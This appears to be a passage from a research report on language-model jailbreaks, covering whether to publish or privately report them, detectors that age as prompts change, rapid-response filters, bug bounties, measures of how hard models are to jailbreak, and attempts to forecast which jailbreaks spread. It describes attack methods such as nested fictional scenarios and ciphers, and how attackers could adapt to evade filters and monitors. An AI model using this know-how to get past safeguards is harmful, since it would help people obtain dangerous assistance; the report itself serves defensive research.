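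Withholding the text also seems unlikely to prevent a ban. Officials acted in June after another company's researchers made a discovery, and they might find the announcement of a universal jailbreak as alarming as the prompt itself. Withholding the text does more to prevent misuse, but that wasn't the reason Pliny gave.

The announcement shows that at least one prominent jailbreaker will sometimes give up the chance to see a prompt spread. People like Pliny therefore don't always publish for credit, but one case doesn't show how common withholding is. Pliny may also have got much of the credit anyway by announcing the result without the text. If other jailbreakers hold back their strongest prompts, public archives will make jailbreaks look weaker than they are.

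### Whether to publish, withhold or report

People who find a jailbreak can publish it, keep it to themselves or report it privately to the developers. The main argument for publishing is that anyone can then test whether the jailbreak works. Every developer also gets the prompt, including small ones that nobody would have thought to notify. A company also can't easily ignore a weakness that its customers can see.

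The argument against publishing is that everyone gets the prompt before there is a patch, and if the jailbreak is universal, they can use it for whatever they like. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an idea of how much time a published attack can save. The speaker's team broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack they already knew. A model released six months later took them more than seven hours. The speaker uses the comparison to show that safeguards had improved, but some of the difference may be because the team already had an attack that worked on the older model.

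Keeping a jailbreak secret avoids giving it to criminals, but it does not fix the weakness. Other people may find the same method on their own, as novices have done in experiments. Announcing that the jailbreak exists, even without revealing the method, could encourage them by showing that a search is likely to succeed. Secrecy therefore makes most sense for a method that would be hard to find again, but the person who found it is poorly placed to judge how hard it would be for others.

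Private reporting is meant to get a weakness fixed before criminals learn of it. Security researchers have long reported software bugs this way, often through an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The center handled two jailbreaks that worked, with almost identical wording, on several companies' chatbots. One of them, called Inception, placed an imaginary scenario inside another. The center's note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), describes the general idea of each jailbreak but doesn't give the prompts. The center notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published the note 50 days later.

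The center says in its summary that various companies sent statements and changed their services, but its detailed list of seven companies includes a statement only from DeepSeek. It lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as not having sent one. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. A company that takes this view may treat such reports as less urgent than software bugs.

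The comparison with software bugs has limits. A good patch usually fixes a bug for everyone who installs it, so publishing the details afterward does little harm. But Shen and colleagues found that a patched jailbreak may work again after someone rewords it. Waiting for a fix before publishing a jailbreak is therefore less of a safeguard, because there may never be a complete fix.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, relays a December 2026 complaint from a security researcher who worked with CERT staff. In July, the researcher described seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two worked on Claude. The researcher reported both, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic went public, the researcher tried one again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says Anthropic doesn't answer emails from people who point out its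 mistakes.

This is one side's account, and part of it could have an innocent explanation. Anthropic may have fixed the problem in one model and lost the fix in a later one, or "resolved" may only have meant that staff had closed the report. The jailbreak was again called Inception. If it is the one in CERT's note, its general idea had been public for 19 months.

The case can't show how Anthropic treats most reports, since people whose jailbreaks the company fixed promptly have little reason to complain. But if the account is accurate, it weakens the argument for private reporting. Someone who gets no answer can keep waiting while the jailbreak still works, or can publish it and hope the attention forces the company to fix it.

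## Experiments on keeping jailbreak detectors up to date

Developers can train a detector, a filter that recognises jailbreak prompts, on jailbreaks that people report privately or post on forums. But people keep rewriting prompts, so a detector trained on one month's jailbreaks will later have to recognise different ones. This change, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, tends to raise the detector's false negative rate, the share of jailbreak prompts it misses.

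### Turning votes into simulated use

Chatbot companies could measure this shift in their own records, but privacy restrictions prevent outside researchers from seeing them. Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset as a substitute. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, dated from February to December 2023. The ordinary requests are from WildChat. Piet and colleagues took about 900 of the jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' archive and relabelled them by hand. The other 3,000 are simulated uses of only 76 prompts from Jailbreak Chat.

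The Internet Archive had saved 188 snapshots of that site, including each prompt's votes. Piet and colleagues used the votes to guess which prompts people were using on each day, and assumed two kinds of user. Novices choose what is already popular, while experienced users choose what is rising. If *v* is a prompt's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), the weights are

novice weight = *v*

experienced weight = d*v*/d*t*

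where d*v*/d*t* is the rate at which the prompt is gaining votes. Negative values count as zero. The chance that a user picks a prompt is its weight divided by the total weight of all the prompts on the site. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts, and each draw had an equal chance of following the novice rule or the experienced one.

Here is an invented example with three prompts:

| Prompt | Net votes | Votes gained that day | Novice's chance | Experienced user's chance | Overall chance |
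|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 300 | 5 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| C | 100 | 15 | 10% | 75% | 42.5% |

Prompt C has the fewest votes but would supply about four of the day's ten jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues call this a simplified model. They assume an equal split between novices and experienced users, and neither rule accounts for whether a prompt still works, except as far as the votes reflect it. In the WildChat logs, by contrast, people often tried DAN briefly but kept returning to less famous prompts.

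The researchers used a different payload for each prompt that lacked one, which stopped a detector from simply memorising a few forbidden questions.

### How a detector aged, and how retraining helped

Piet and colleagues built their detector by adapting a small open language model from Meta and training it on the first month of data, which people had labelled. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary requests, a false positive rate of 0.1%. A filter's false positive rate has to be about this low because ordinary requests far outnumber jailbreaks, and every false alarm affects someone who did nothing wrong.

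Left unchanged, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later, averaging about 4% over the whole period. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week on its own labels. The current version labelled the week's new prompts as jailbreaks or ordinary requests, and the researchers trained the next version as if those labels were correct. This cut the average share of jailbreaks missed to 0.3%. Retraining with correct human labels for every prompt did no better.

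Self-labelling can work when new jailbreaks resemble earlier ones. As a simplified example, suppose a detector catches any prompt that shares at least half its wording with a jailbreak in its training data. Version 2 of a prompt keeps 70% of version 1's wording. Version 3 keeps 70% of version 2's wording but only 45% of version 1's. A detector trained only on version 1 will catch version 2, but it will miss version 3 unless it first retrains on version 2.

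If version 3 arrives before version 2, the detector labels version 3 harmless, and retraining on that label makes the mistake worse. A completely new kind of jailbreak would cause the same problem.

The method also needs enough labelled data to start with. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector missed at a false positive rate of 0.3% when people labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month.

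| Retraining | First week labelled | First month labelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Weekly, on its own labels | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Weekly, on human labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

When a detector started with only a week of human labels, retraining it every two months on its own labels was no better than never retraining it. A smaller model also gained little from its own labels, even after a month of human labels. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 6.5% to 5.4%, compared with 0.3% when people labelled everything.

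A self-labelling detector would probably do worse on real traffic, because jailbreaks are likely to be rarer there than in JailbreaksOverTime, where they make up about a sixth of the prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 20 of the dataset's ordinary requests, which is few compared with its nearly 3,900 jailbreaks. If a company received a million requests, 1,000 of them jailbreaks, the same detector would catch 997 jailbreaks and wrongly flag 999 ordinary requests. About half of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks in its next round of training would then be harmless. The company could have people check the flagged prompts, but it would lose some of the saving that makes self-labelling attractive.

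### A monitor that tests what prompts do

To catch new kinds of jailbreak, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests a prompt's effect instead of its wording. When a toxicity detector flags a chatbot's answer, a language model separates the user's prompt into a template and a payload. The system then puts ten known harmful requests into the template, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small open model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system counts the template as a universal jailbreak.

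Requiring a prompt to elicit several kinds of harm helps to exclude prompts written for a single purpose. For example, a long erotic story tends to produce more erotica no matter what request someone inserts into it.

The monitor needs no labelled examples, and its performance did not decline over the ten months. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. But the monitor did much better than the self-trained detector on jailbreaks from two computer programs that were not represented in the training data. Of those that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% from one program and 79% from the other. The self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

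The monitor is triggered only by a harmful answer, so the first person to use a new jailbreak will get such an answer. Piet and colleagues argue that a jailbreak will trigger the monitor soon after it becomes widely used. That is reasonable for a prompt that thousands of people paste, but the monitor has far fewer chances to detect a prompt that someone keeps private.

The monitor also depends on toxicity scores, which can miss calmly worded instructions, as the low scores for answers to early DAN prompts suggest. It tests templates on a different model from the one users were talking to, so it may miss a jailbreak that works only on the users' model. Piet and colleagues suggest using it mainly to find suspicious prompts for people to examine.

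### Do universal jailbreaks change slowly?

Piet and colleagues say self-labelling worked because universal jailbreaks evolve slowly. The best evidence is that the detector they never retrained still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the final month. Some of the large prompt families in Shen and colleagues' archive also lasted most of 2023.

Part of the slowness, however, comes from how the dataset was built. The novice rule uses total votes, and people rarely withdraw a vote when a prompt stops working. Old favourites therefore stay in the simulated traffic, though real users may have abandoned them. On average, each of the 76 prompts appears about 39 times with different payloads, so a detector that has learnt one copy should easily detect the rest.

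This repetition may hide a higher false negative rate for new prompts. Suppose 80% of the last month's jailbreaks used prompts that had appeared in the first month, and the detector caught them all. To miss 5.5% overall, it would have to miss 27.5% of the rest. The true proportions may be quite different, but a separate false negative rate for new prompts would test the claim better.

The payloads don't drift, because the researchers drew them at random from the same collection throughout. To make the two sources of jailbreaks more alike, the researchers also ended many prompts with a short connecting phrase and a place for the payload. A detector could learn to recognise these constant features and appear to cope better with changes in wording than it does.

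Piet and colleagues started each Jailbreak Chat prompt on its peak day, when it received the most net votes, and ignored its earlier votes. A few people probably used a prompt before it became popular, and those early uses would have given a self-training detector some warning, so this choice may have made the test harder for the detector than real use would be.

The dataset also leaves out jailbreaks that take several messages and those written for a single request. Of 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' archive, Piet and colleagues judged only about a third to be universal, and they removed 1,036 as single-purpose role-play. This fits poorly with their belief that most jailbreaks in real use are universal. The prompts the dataset excludes may also change at a different pace from those it includes.

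The most serious limitation of these experiments is the assumption that attackers do not adapt to the detector. In 2023, jailbreakers were trying to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, and the detector did not yet exist. If a company had used it, people would have discarded the prompts it blocked and shared the ones it missed. Suppose that 10,000 different prompts are in circulation and the detector misses 0.3%, or 30 of them. If users copy only those 30, copies of them could soon make up most of the prompts in circulation. A low false negative rate on last week's prompts would then be a poor predictor of the rate on next week's prompts.

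Prompts may also be replaced faster now. On the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, most jailbreaks after late 2024 lasted only a few days or a week. A detector that retrains weekly could miss a prompt for much of the time it works. The claim that jailbreaks change slowly is therefore fairly well supported for the wording of popular public prompts in 2023, but poorly supported for jailbreaks that have to get past a modern filter.

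### Training on variants before people write them

A self-training detector can only learn from new versions of a jailbreak after users have produced them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used a language model to produce them instead. They aimed to block similar jailbreaks quickly after seeing one example of a new one, since even strong defences had sometimes failed within hours of release.

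The researchers began with six published jailbreak methods. For each method, they gave the language model a successful example and had it make 1,000 attempts at writing similar prompts for other harmful requests. They used the resulting prompts and ordinary requests from WildChat in five kinds of defence, ranging from a simple search for suspicious text patterns to an input filter retrained on the new examples.

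The researchers tested the defences on three language models. One set of test prompts used each jailbreak method in the same form as the example but contained different harmful requests. Another used an altered form that the defence had not seen, to imitate attackers who adapt an existing jailbreak.

The retrained filter did best. Given one example of each method, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the familiar forms and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. Text patterns also worked well on the familiar forms but much less well on the altered ones.

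Most of the benefit depended on the generated variants. The average attack success rate across both sets of tests was 12% when Peng and colleagues trained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% when they used the full number of variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped this filter too, though not consistently, and made little difference to the other defences.

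The generated prompts could supply the intermediate versions that self-labelling needs. In the earlier example, a language model might write something like version 2 before any user did, and so prepare the filter for version 3. It is unclear whether the model would write the same versions as people on forums. Peng and colleagues chose the altered forms themselves, and each was still recognisably the same method, so a 15-fold reduction is little evidence of how their approach would perform against an entirely new one.

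The filter also caused few extra refusals of ordinary requests, but this result may overstate its performance because Peng and colleagues both trained and tested it on requests from WildChat. They acknowledge that some of the improvement probably came from adapting the filter to that source.

Peng and colleagues' experiment begins after someone has noticed the first successful jailbreak. They assume that developers can find it by examining answers after users have received them. This may be acceptable when one answer does little damage, but it's a poor defence if one answer could help someone cause a disaster. They also point out that attackers who know how this defence works may design jailbreaks to exploit it.

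Many early jailbreakers tried their prompts on minor requests, such as getting a chatbot to swear, and posted the results. This warned developers about jailbreaks before anyone used them for something dangerous. Forum bans may now mean that developers get less warning.

### Filters and bounties in 2026

Anthropic used rapid response in practice after the Amazon researchers jailbroke Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained its new filter between 12 June 2026, when the export controls took effect, and 30 June, when the government lifted them.

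The filter's success rate of over 99% against the reported technique is comparable to Peng and colleagues' results on familiar forms, but Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions. The new filter also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, as might be expected, since the reported prompts closely resembled ordinary requests to find and fix bugs. This problem barely appeared in the experiment.

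Anthropic makes its filters block some requests that are probably harmless so that a jailbreak that barely gets past them should reach only material of little use to an attacker. For Fable 5, the company made this safety margin larger than in any earlier release. When the filter flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a false alarm usually leads to a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology filter to flag many fewer harmless requests, so keeping a detector up to date can also mean making it less strict.

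Running costs limit which detectors developers can use. Anthropic says that its first constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. The second generation checks every conversation using signals from inside the model, which takes little computation. It sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, so it adds only about 1% to computing costs. Testers found one serious weakness in the system in 198,000 attempts.

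Companies also pay people to find jailbreaks, which gives developers examples before the jailbreaks spread. Sharma and colleagues' contest produced no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic says someone found one in what was apparently a later bounty programme. In 2026 Anthropic opened another programme, for jailbreaks that could help with computer attacks, on HackerOne, a site where companies receive reports of security flaws.

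Bounties work only if people would rather report a jailbreak than use, sell or post it. They may attract professionals more than people who jailbreak for fun, who can get attention by posting their jailbreaks instead. They also give developers a biased sample, because participants look for the kinds of jailbreaks that developers pay for.

Developers must then decide which reports to deal with first. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with four parts: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily someone could obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the highest score on the last part, while one that a trusted person keeps confidential gets zero. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated zero overall, however widely people share it.

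OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, roughly 80 years on a single chip, to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for computer attacks in every round of testing before the launch, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that testers reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

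OpenAI also retests newer models against jailbreaks it already knows about, which should reveal whether earlier fixes have been lost. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests for computer attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores measure progress against known attacks, but they don't measure how long it would take someone to find a new one.

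### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures this directly, by timing its own experts. As of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The time they needed varied enormously. The report and the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, by the institute's Xander Davies, give these comparisons:

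| Comparison | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

In the first comparison, safeguards appear to have become about 40 times stronger in six months, but some of that gap may be a difference between companies rather than progress over time. The institute doesn't name the models or say that one company made both, and recent models from different companies can differ tenfold.

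Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is testing and what they have already learnt, and two models are a small sample. The comparison also covers biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics. A model that takes hours to jailbreak for one kind of request may take minutes for another, which partly explains why companies report strong safeguards while people post screenshots of jailbreaks of the same models.

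Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack contest, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. The UK AI Security Institute's attacks became more sophisticated as defences improved, unlike those in the chat logs that Creo and colleagues studied. In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak.

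*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how hard jailbreaks are to find in money instead of time. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, and a program recombined the parts and tested the results on four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, a looser standard than Anthropic's. The estimated cost of finding one that worked in every field tested was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

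The result for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict the UK institute's findings. The institute's experts tested versions from before the launch and could invent new methods, while FAR.AI's program recombined known parts. OpenAI had also blocked the reported jailbreaks by the time it released the model. FAR.AI's costs are for an attacker who already has its program, and it says a skilled person could find many more jailbreaks for some models.

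Both measures reflect how hard it is to find a jailbreak, but copying one is much easier. If someone had posted the attack that took the institute over seven hours to develop, other people could have skipped most of that work until the developer blocked it. A filter that makes jailbreaks hard to find therefore protects much less if developers are slow to respond once one starts to spread.

Old jailbreaks can also still work on other companies' chatbots after one company has blocked them. FAR.AI found that some prompts that worked on the weaker models used parts from public forums and code-sharing sites, and that other developers already had defences against every type of attack that succeeded. So people have a reason to keep copying a prompt that no longer works on the best-defended chatbots.

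## Can developers forecast which jailbreaks will spread?

Retraining and bounties deal with jailbreaks that somebody has already found. Developers could act sooner if they knew which ones were about to spread. But forecasting could mean predicting which prompt will become popular, which idea will return in new wording, which models a jailbreak will work on, or when it will stop working. Being able to predict one of these doesn't mean developers can predict the others.

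### Which prompt will become popular

In the best experiment on predicting popularity, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One in five participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

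They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the website listed the most downloaded songs first. To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads across worlds:

*u* = average of |*m*<sub>j</sub> − *m*<sub>k</sub>| over all pairs of worlds

Here *m*<sub>j</sub> is the song's share of downloads in world *j*. If a song had 10% in one world, 4% in another and 1% in a third, the gaps would be 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, so *u*, their average, would be 6 points.

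In both experiments, a song's success varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. It varied most in the second experiment, where the ranking made popularity more obvious. Songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove this uncertainty.

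The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each, because the participants differed. About 36% were female in the first and 74% in the second, though the researchers doubt that this had much effect.

Jailbreak Chat resembled the second experiment because it put the prompts with the most votes at the top. If jailbreaks spread the way songs do, a developer who tests new prompts could rule out the ones with no chance of spreading but couldn't predict which of the rest will become popular. Jailbreaks may be somewhat more predictable than songs because people soon notice when a prompt fails, and a song can't fail in the same way. But developers also patch jailbreaks, which could make their spread harder to predict.

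*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Inflating a jailbreak's votes might therefore make it spread, and a developer's published forecast might do the same by drawing attention to the prompt.

### Predicting growth from the first shares

Developers could also wait for a few people to share a prompt before making a forecast. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) tested how well early sharing predicts later sharing, using 150,572 public photos that people uploaded to Facebook in June 2013. Each was reshared at least five times within 28 days. A statistical model used information about the first five reshares to predict whether the photo would reach ten.

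The researchers chose this target because guessing would be right only about half the time. The number of reshares followed a power law with an exponent of about 2, similar to the pattern Adamic and other colleagues found in copied status updates. With that exponent, roughly *x*/*y* of the photos with at least *x* reshares go on to reach *y*, so about half of those that reach five also reach ten.

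| Information the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of the early reshares and views | 78.0% |
| Who reshared the photo | 73.0% |
| How the resharers were connected | 67.1% |
| Who posted it | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

Timing alone predicted spread almost as well as all the factors combined, while content alone did only slightly better than guessing. The predictions also improved as the researchers observed more reshares, even though they were then predicting further growth.

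Cheng and colleagues also compared copies of the same photo that different people had uploaded. Most copies got few reshares and one or two got many, which fits the music experiment. But when the model was given ten copies and their early reshares, it picked the most successful one about half the time, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. So a photo's success can be hard to predict from its content but fairly predictable once people start sharing it.

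For jailbreaks, this suggests that developers should pay more attention to how quickly a prompt is being copied than to its wording. Piet and colleagues built a similar signal into their simulated users, but they didn't test whether recent gains in votes predict later ones. Early popularity may also predict new variations better than it predicts further exact copies, since Coscia found that typical posts with a newly popular phrase did worse the next day.

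Doubling is a modest target, though. By the *x*/*y* rule, only about one in 1,000 photos with five reshares would reach 5,000. A model that correctly predicts the next doubling four times out of five is still far from being able to identify a jailbreak that will spread as widely as DAN.

Facebook also had complete records of resharing, whereas most people who use a jailbreak paste it privately. Accuracy was just under 70% for photos from individual users, which jailbreak posts are more like, compared with over 80% for photos from the pages of brands, celebrities and other public figures.

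Another early sign might be how widely a prompt has already spread. *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* (2012) proposes counting how many separate clusters of linked blogs mention a meme soon after it appears. For a jailbreak, the equivalent would be the number of forums and Discord servers where people have posted it. In 2023, prompts usually took weeks to reach the prompt-sharing websites that Shen and colleagues studied, which would have left time to use this signal, but many jailbreaks on criminal forums now stop working much sooner.

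### Which ideas will return in new wording

A forecast can easily be accurate if it is too general to be useful. People will almost certainly keep asking chatbots to play characters without rules, but a developer needs to know how common this will be or what form it will take.

The answer also depends on who writes the prompts. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking the safeguards of released models. Nineteen disguise the request and the answer with a cipher. In the contest described in *Guarding the Guardrails*, by contrast, participants relied most on impersonation and fiction. The 28 jailbreaks are not a random sample, so they can't show how common ciphers are. But developers who base a forecast on what amateurs post could easily miss what experts will try next.

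Researchers could test such forecasts by sorting prompts into a fixed list of techniques, such as the 35 that Inie and colleagues identified, and predicting each technique's share of the next quarter's new prompts. A forecasting method is useful only if its errors are smaller than those from assuming that the shares will stay the same.

Developers already make a kind of forecast when they generate variants of a jailbreak to train a filter, as Peng and colleagues did. Developers could check later archives to see how many of those variants people went on to write. It wouldn't matter for this check whether people copied an idea or thought of it themselves.

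### Which models a jailbreak will work on

Researchers have made more progress in predicting which models are vulnerable. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why some jailbreaks transfer from one model to another. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models, collecting ten answers to each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it met the request. They measured a prompt's strength on the first model by its average score and based its success on the second on its best score.

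They also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. A model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers across 10,000 harmless prompts to find each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model. Similarity is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in either. If the models shared 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity would be 60 ÷ 140, or about 0.43.

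A prompt's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on another when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar. To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained some models to imitate other models' harmless answers, which in one case raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitators then transferred better to the models being imitated, which is better evidence of causation than the correlation alone.

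Developers can compare their own models in this way, but outsiders can't see the internal numbers of most commercial chatbots. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, use only a model's answers. They ask every model the same questions and place models that give similar answers close together on a kind of map. They then use the attack success rates of a new model's neighbours to help predict its own.

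Researchers collected data from 82 models and used 79 of them for prediction. A full evaluation took 2,622 prompts, almost all harmful. With only 50 prompts, their method could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and random ranking would get about 0.25.

Most of this saving comes from counting how many prompts a model answers. With 50 prompts, that count already gives a good estimate, and the combined method gave it 84% of the weight. The map was more useful when the researchers could test only a few prompts. With five, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for counting.

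Helm and colleagues also tested 100 versions of a single Google model that differed only in the instructions they received before the user's message. Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80%. Knowing which model an app uses is therefore not enough to predict whether a jailbreak will work on it.

Neither study forecasts what people will copy. Both use fixed sets of prompts that nobody in the experiment chose, edited or shared, so the results don't depend on how widely any prompt spread. The results could still help with a forecast, because a prompt that works on many chatbots gives more people a reason to copy it. They might also show which chatbots people will try a prompt on after one company blocks it.

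### When a jailbreak will stop working

A jailbreak's lifespan depends largely on what the developer does, so the developer is in the best position to predict it. Outsiders can only estimate it from how long earlier jailbreaks lasted. In the simplest model, a working prompt has the same probability *p* of being blocked every day, and the probability that it still works after *t* days is

(1 − *p*)^*t*

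If *p* were 10%, the prompt would have a 48% chance of surviving a week and a 4% chance of surviving 30 days. The real risk is unlikely to be constant. Developers may become more likely to patch a prompt as it spreads, as in the earlier model of copying and patching, and a new version of a chatbot can stop many prompts at once.

Public archives are little help in estimating *p* because they record when people posted a prompt, not when it last worked. To find out when prompts stop working, researchers would need to run the same ones on the same chatbot every day. They would also have to decide what counts as no longer working, since a prompt's success rate may fall from nine times in ten to once in ten, and a small rewording may restore it.

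If a developer blocks a prompt because they expect it to spread, the prompt may never become popular, and the forecast will look like a false alarm.

### How security teams forecast software attacks

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of which jailbreak prompts will spread. The closest equivalent in computer security is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a known software flaw within the next 30 days. Experts developed it through FIRST, an international association of security teams, because organisations have more flaws than they can fix. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) cite research on hundreds of companies, which fixed a median of 15.5% of their open flaws each month.

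Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version of EPSS, which uses 1,477 variables for each flaw. A machine-learning program compares these with the dates on which networks of sensors detected attempted attacks. The researchers trained it on data up to the end of October 2022 and tested it on attacks that December. Within 30 days, attackers targeted 78.5% of the flaws that scored at least 36%. Those made up 67.8% of all the flaws attackers targeted in that time.

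The fifth and current version came out in June 2026. Empirical Security, which runs the model and sells support for it, reports a score of 0.633 in *EPSS V5 Is Here*, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. Outsiders can't rebuild the system to check these figures because, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or code.

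They can, however, test the published scores. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) tested the fourth version on 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. It selected the 5% of flaws (1,919) with the highest scores 30 days after publication. Over the next 180 days, 40 of the 38,368 flaws entered a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The selection included 16 of those 40, while a random one would have included about two. Even so, more than 99% of the selected flaws did not enter the catalogue. In a smaller group from early 2026, the same method selected three of the 11 flaws that entered the catalogue, one fewer than a ranking by severity did.

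The tests measured different things, so these results are not directly comparable with those of Jacobs and colleagues, which look much better. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that the sensors detect attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month, so far more flaws are attacked than enter the catalogue. Martinuz and Ceravolo also left out flaws that were already in the catalogue. The results of a jailbreak forecast would also depend on the outcome it predicted, because predicting that somebody will reuse a prompt is much easier than predicting that thousands of people will.

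Some of the information that EPSS uses has an equivalent for jailbreaks:

| EPSS input | Equivalent for jailbreaks | Can researchers get it? |
|---|---|---|
| A public list that gives each flaw its own number | A list of prompt families | No standard list exists |
| Attempted attacks detected by sensors | Uses of a prompt in chatbot logs | Companies hold most of this data |
| Published code for exploiting the flaw | The posted prompt itself | Yes, if it is public |
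| Mentions on social media and websites | Posts, votes and comments | Partly, and bans remove some of it |
| Inclusion in hacking tools | Inclusion in testing tools and paid services | Partly, because sellers hide their prompts |
| The software's maker | The models the prompt works on | Yes, by testing |
| Severity and type of flaw | Harm enabled and technique used | Yes, but people have to judge it |
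| Days since publication | Days since the first post | Roughly, because private sharing may come first |

The most important missing data are records of attempted use. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million observations of attacks over six and a half years, whereas outside researchers studying jailbreaks have only a few collections of chat logs. A chatbot company could build a similar record from its own logs, but it wouldn't see what happened on its competitors' services.

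EPSS counts an attempted attack whether or not it succeeds. Chatbot companies could likewise count how many people try a prompt. This would make it easier to judge a forecast after a patch, because some people would keep trying the blocked prompt. Attempts would still drop as people learned that it had stopped working, so the patch would still make the forecast somewhat harder to judge.

### Why most alarms may be false

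Very few prompts spread widely, so even a good predictor would raise many false alarms, as detectors do when jailbreaks are rare. In an invented example, people post 1,000 new prompts and ten spread widely. If a predictor caught eight of the ten and wrongly flagged 50 others, 50 of its 58 flags would be false alarms.

| | Spread widely | Did not spread widely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 50 | 58 |
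| Not flagged | 2 | 940 | 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only eight of the 58 alarms, or about 14%, are right, although the predictor wrongly flags just 5% of the prompts that don't spread. Its overall accuracy is about 94.8%, lower than the roughly 99% that a predictor would achieve by never raising an alarm.

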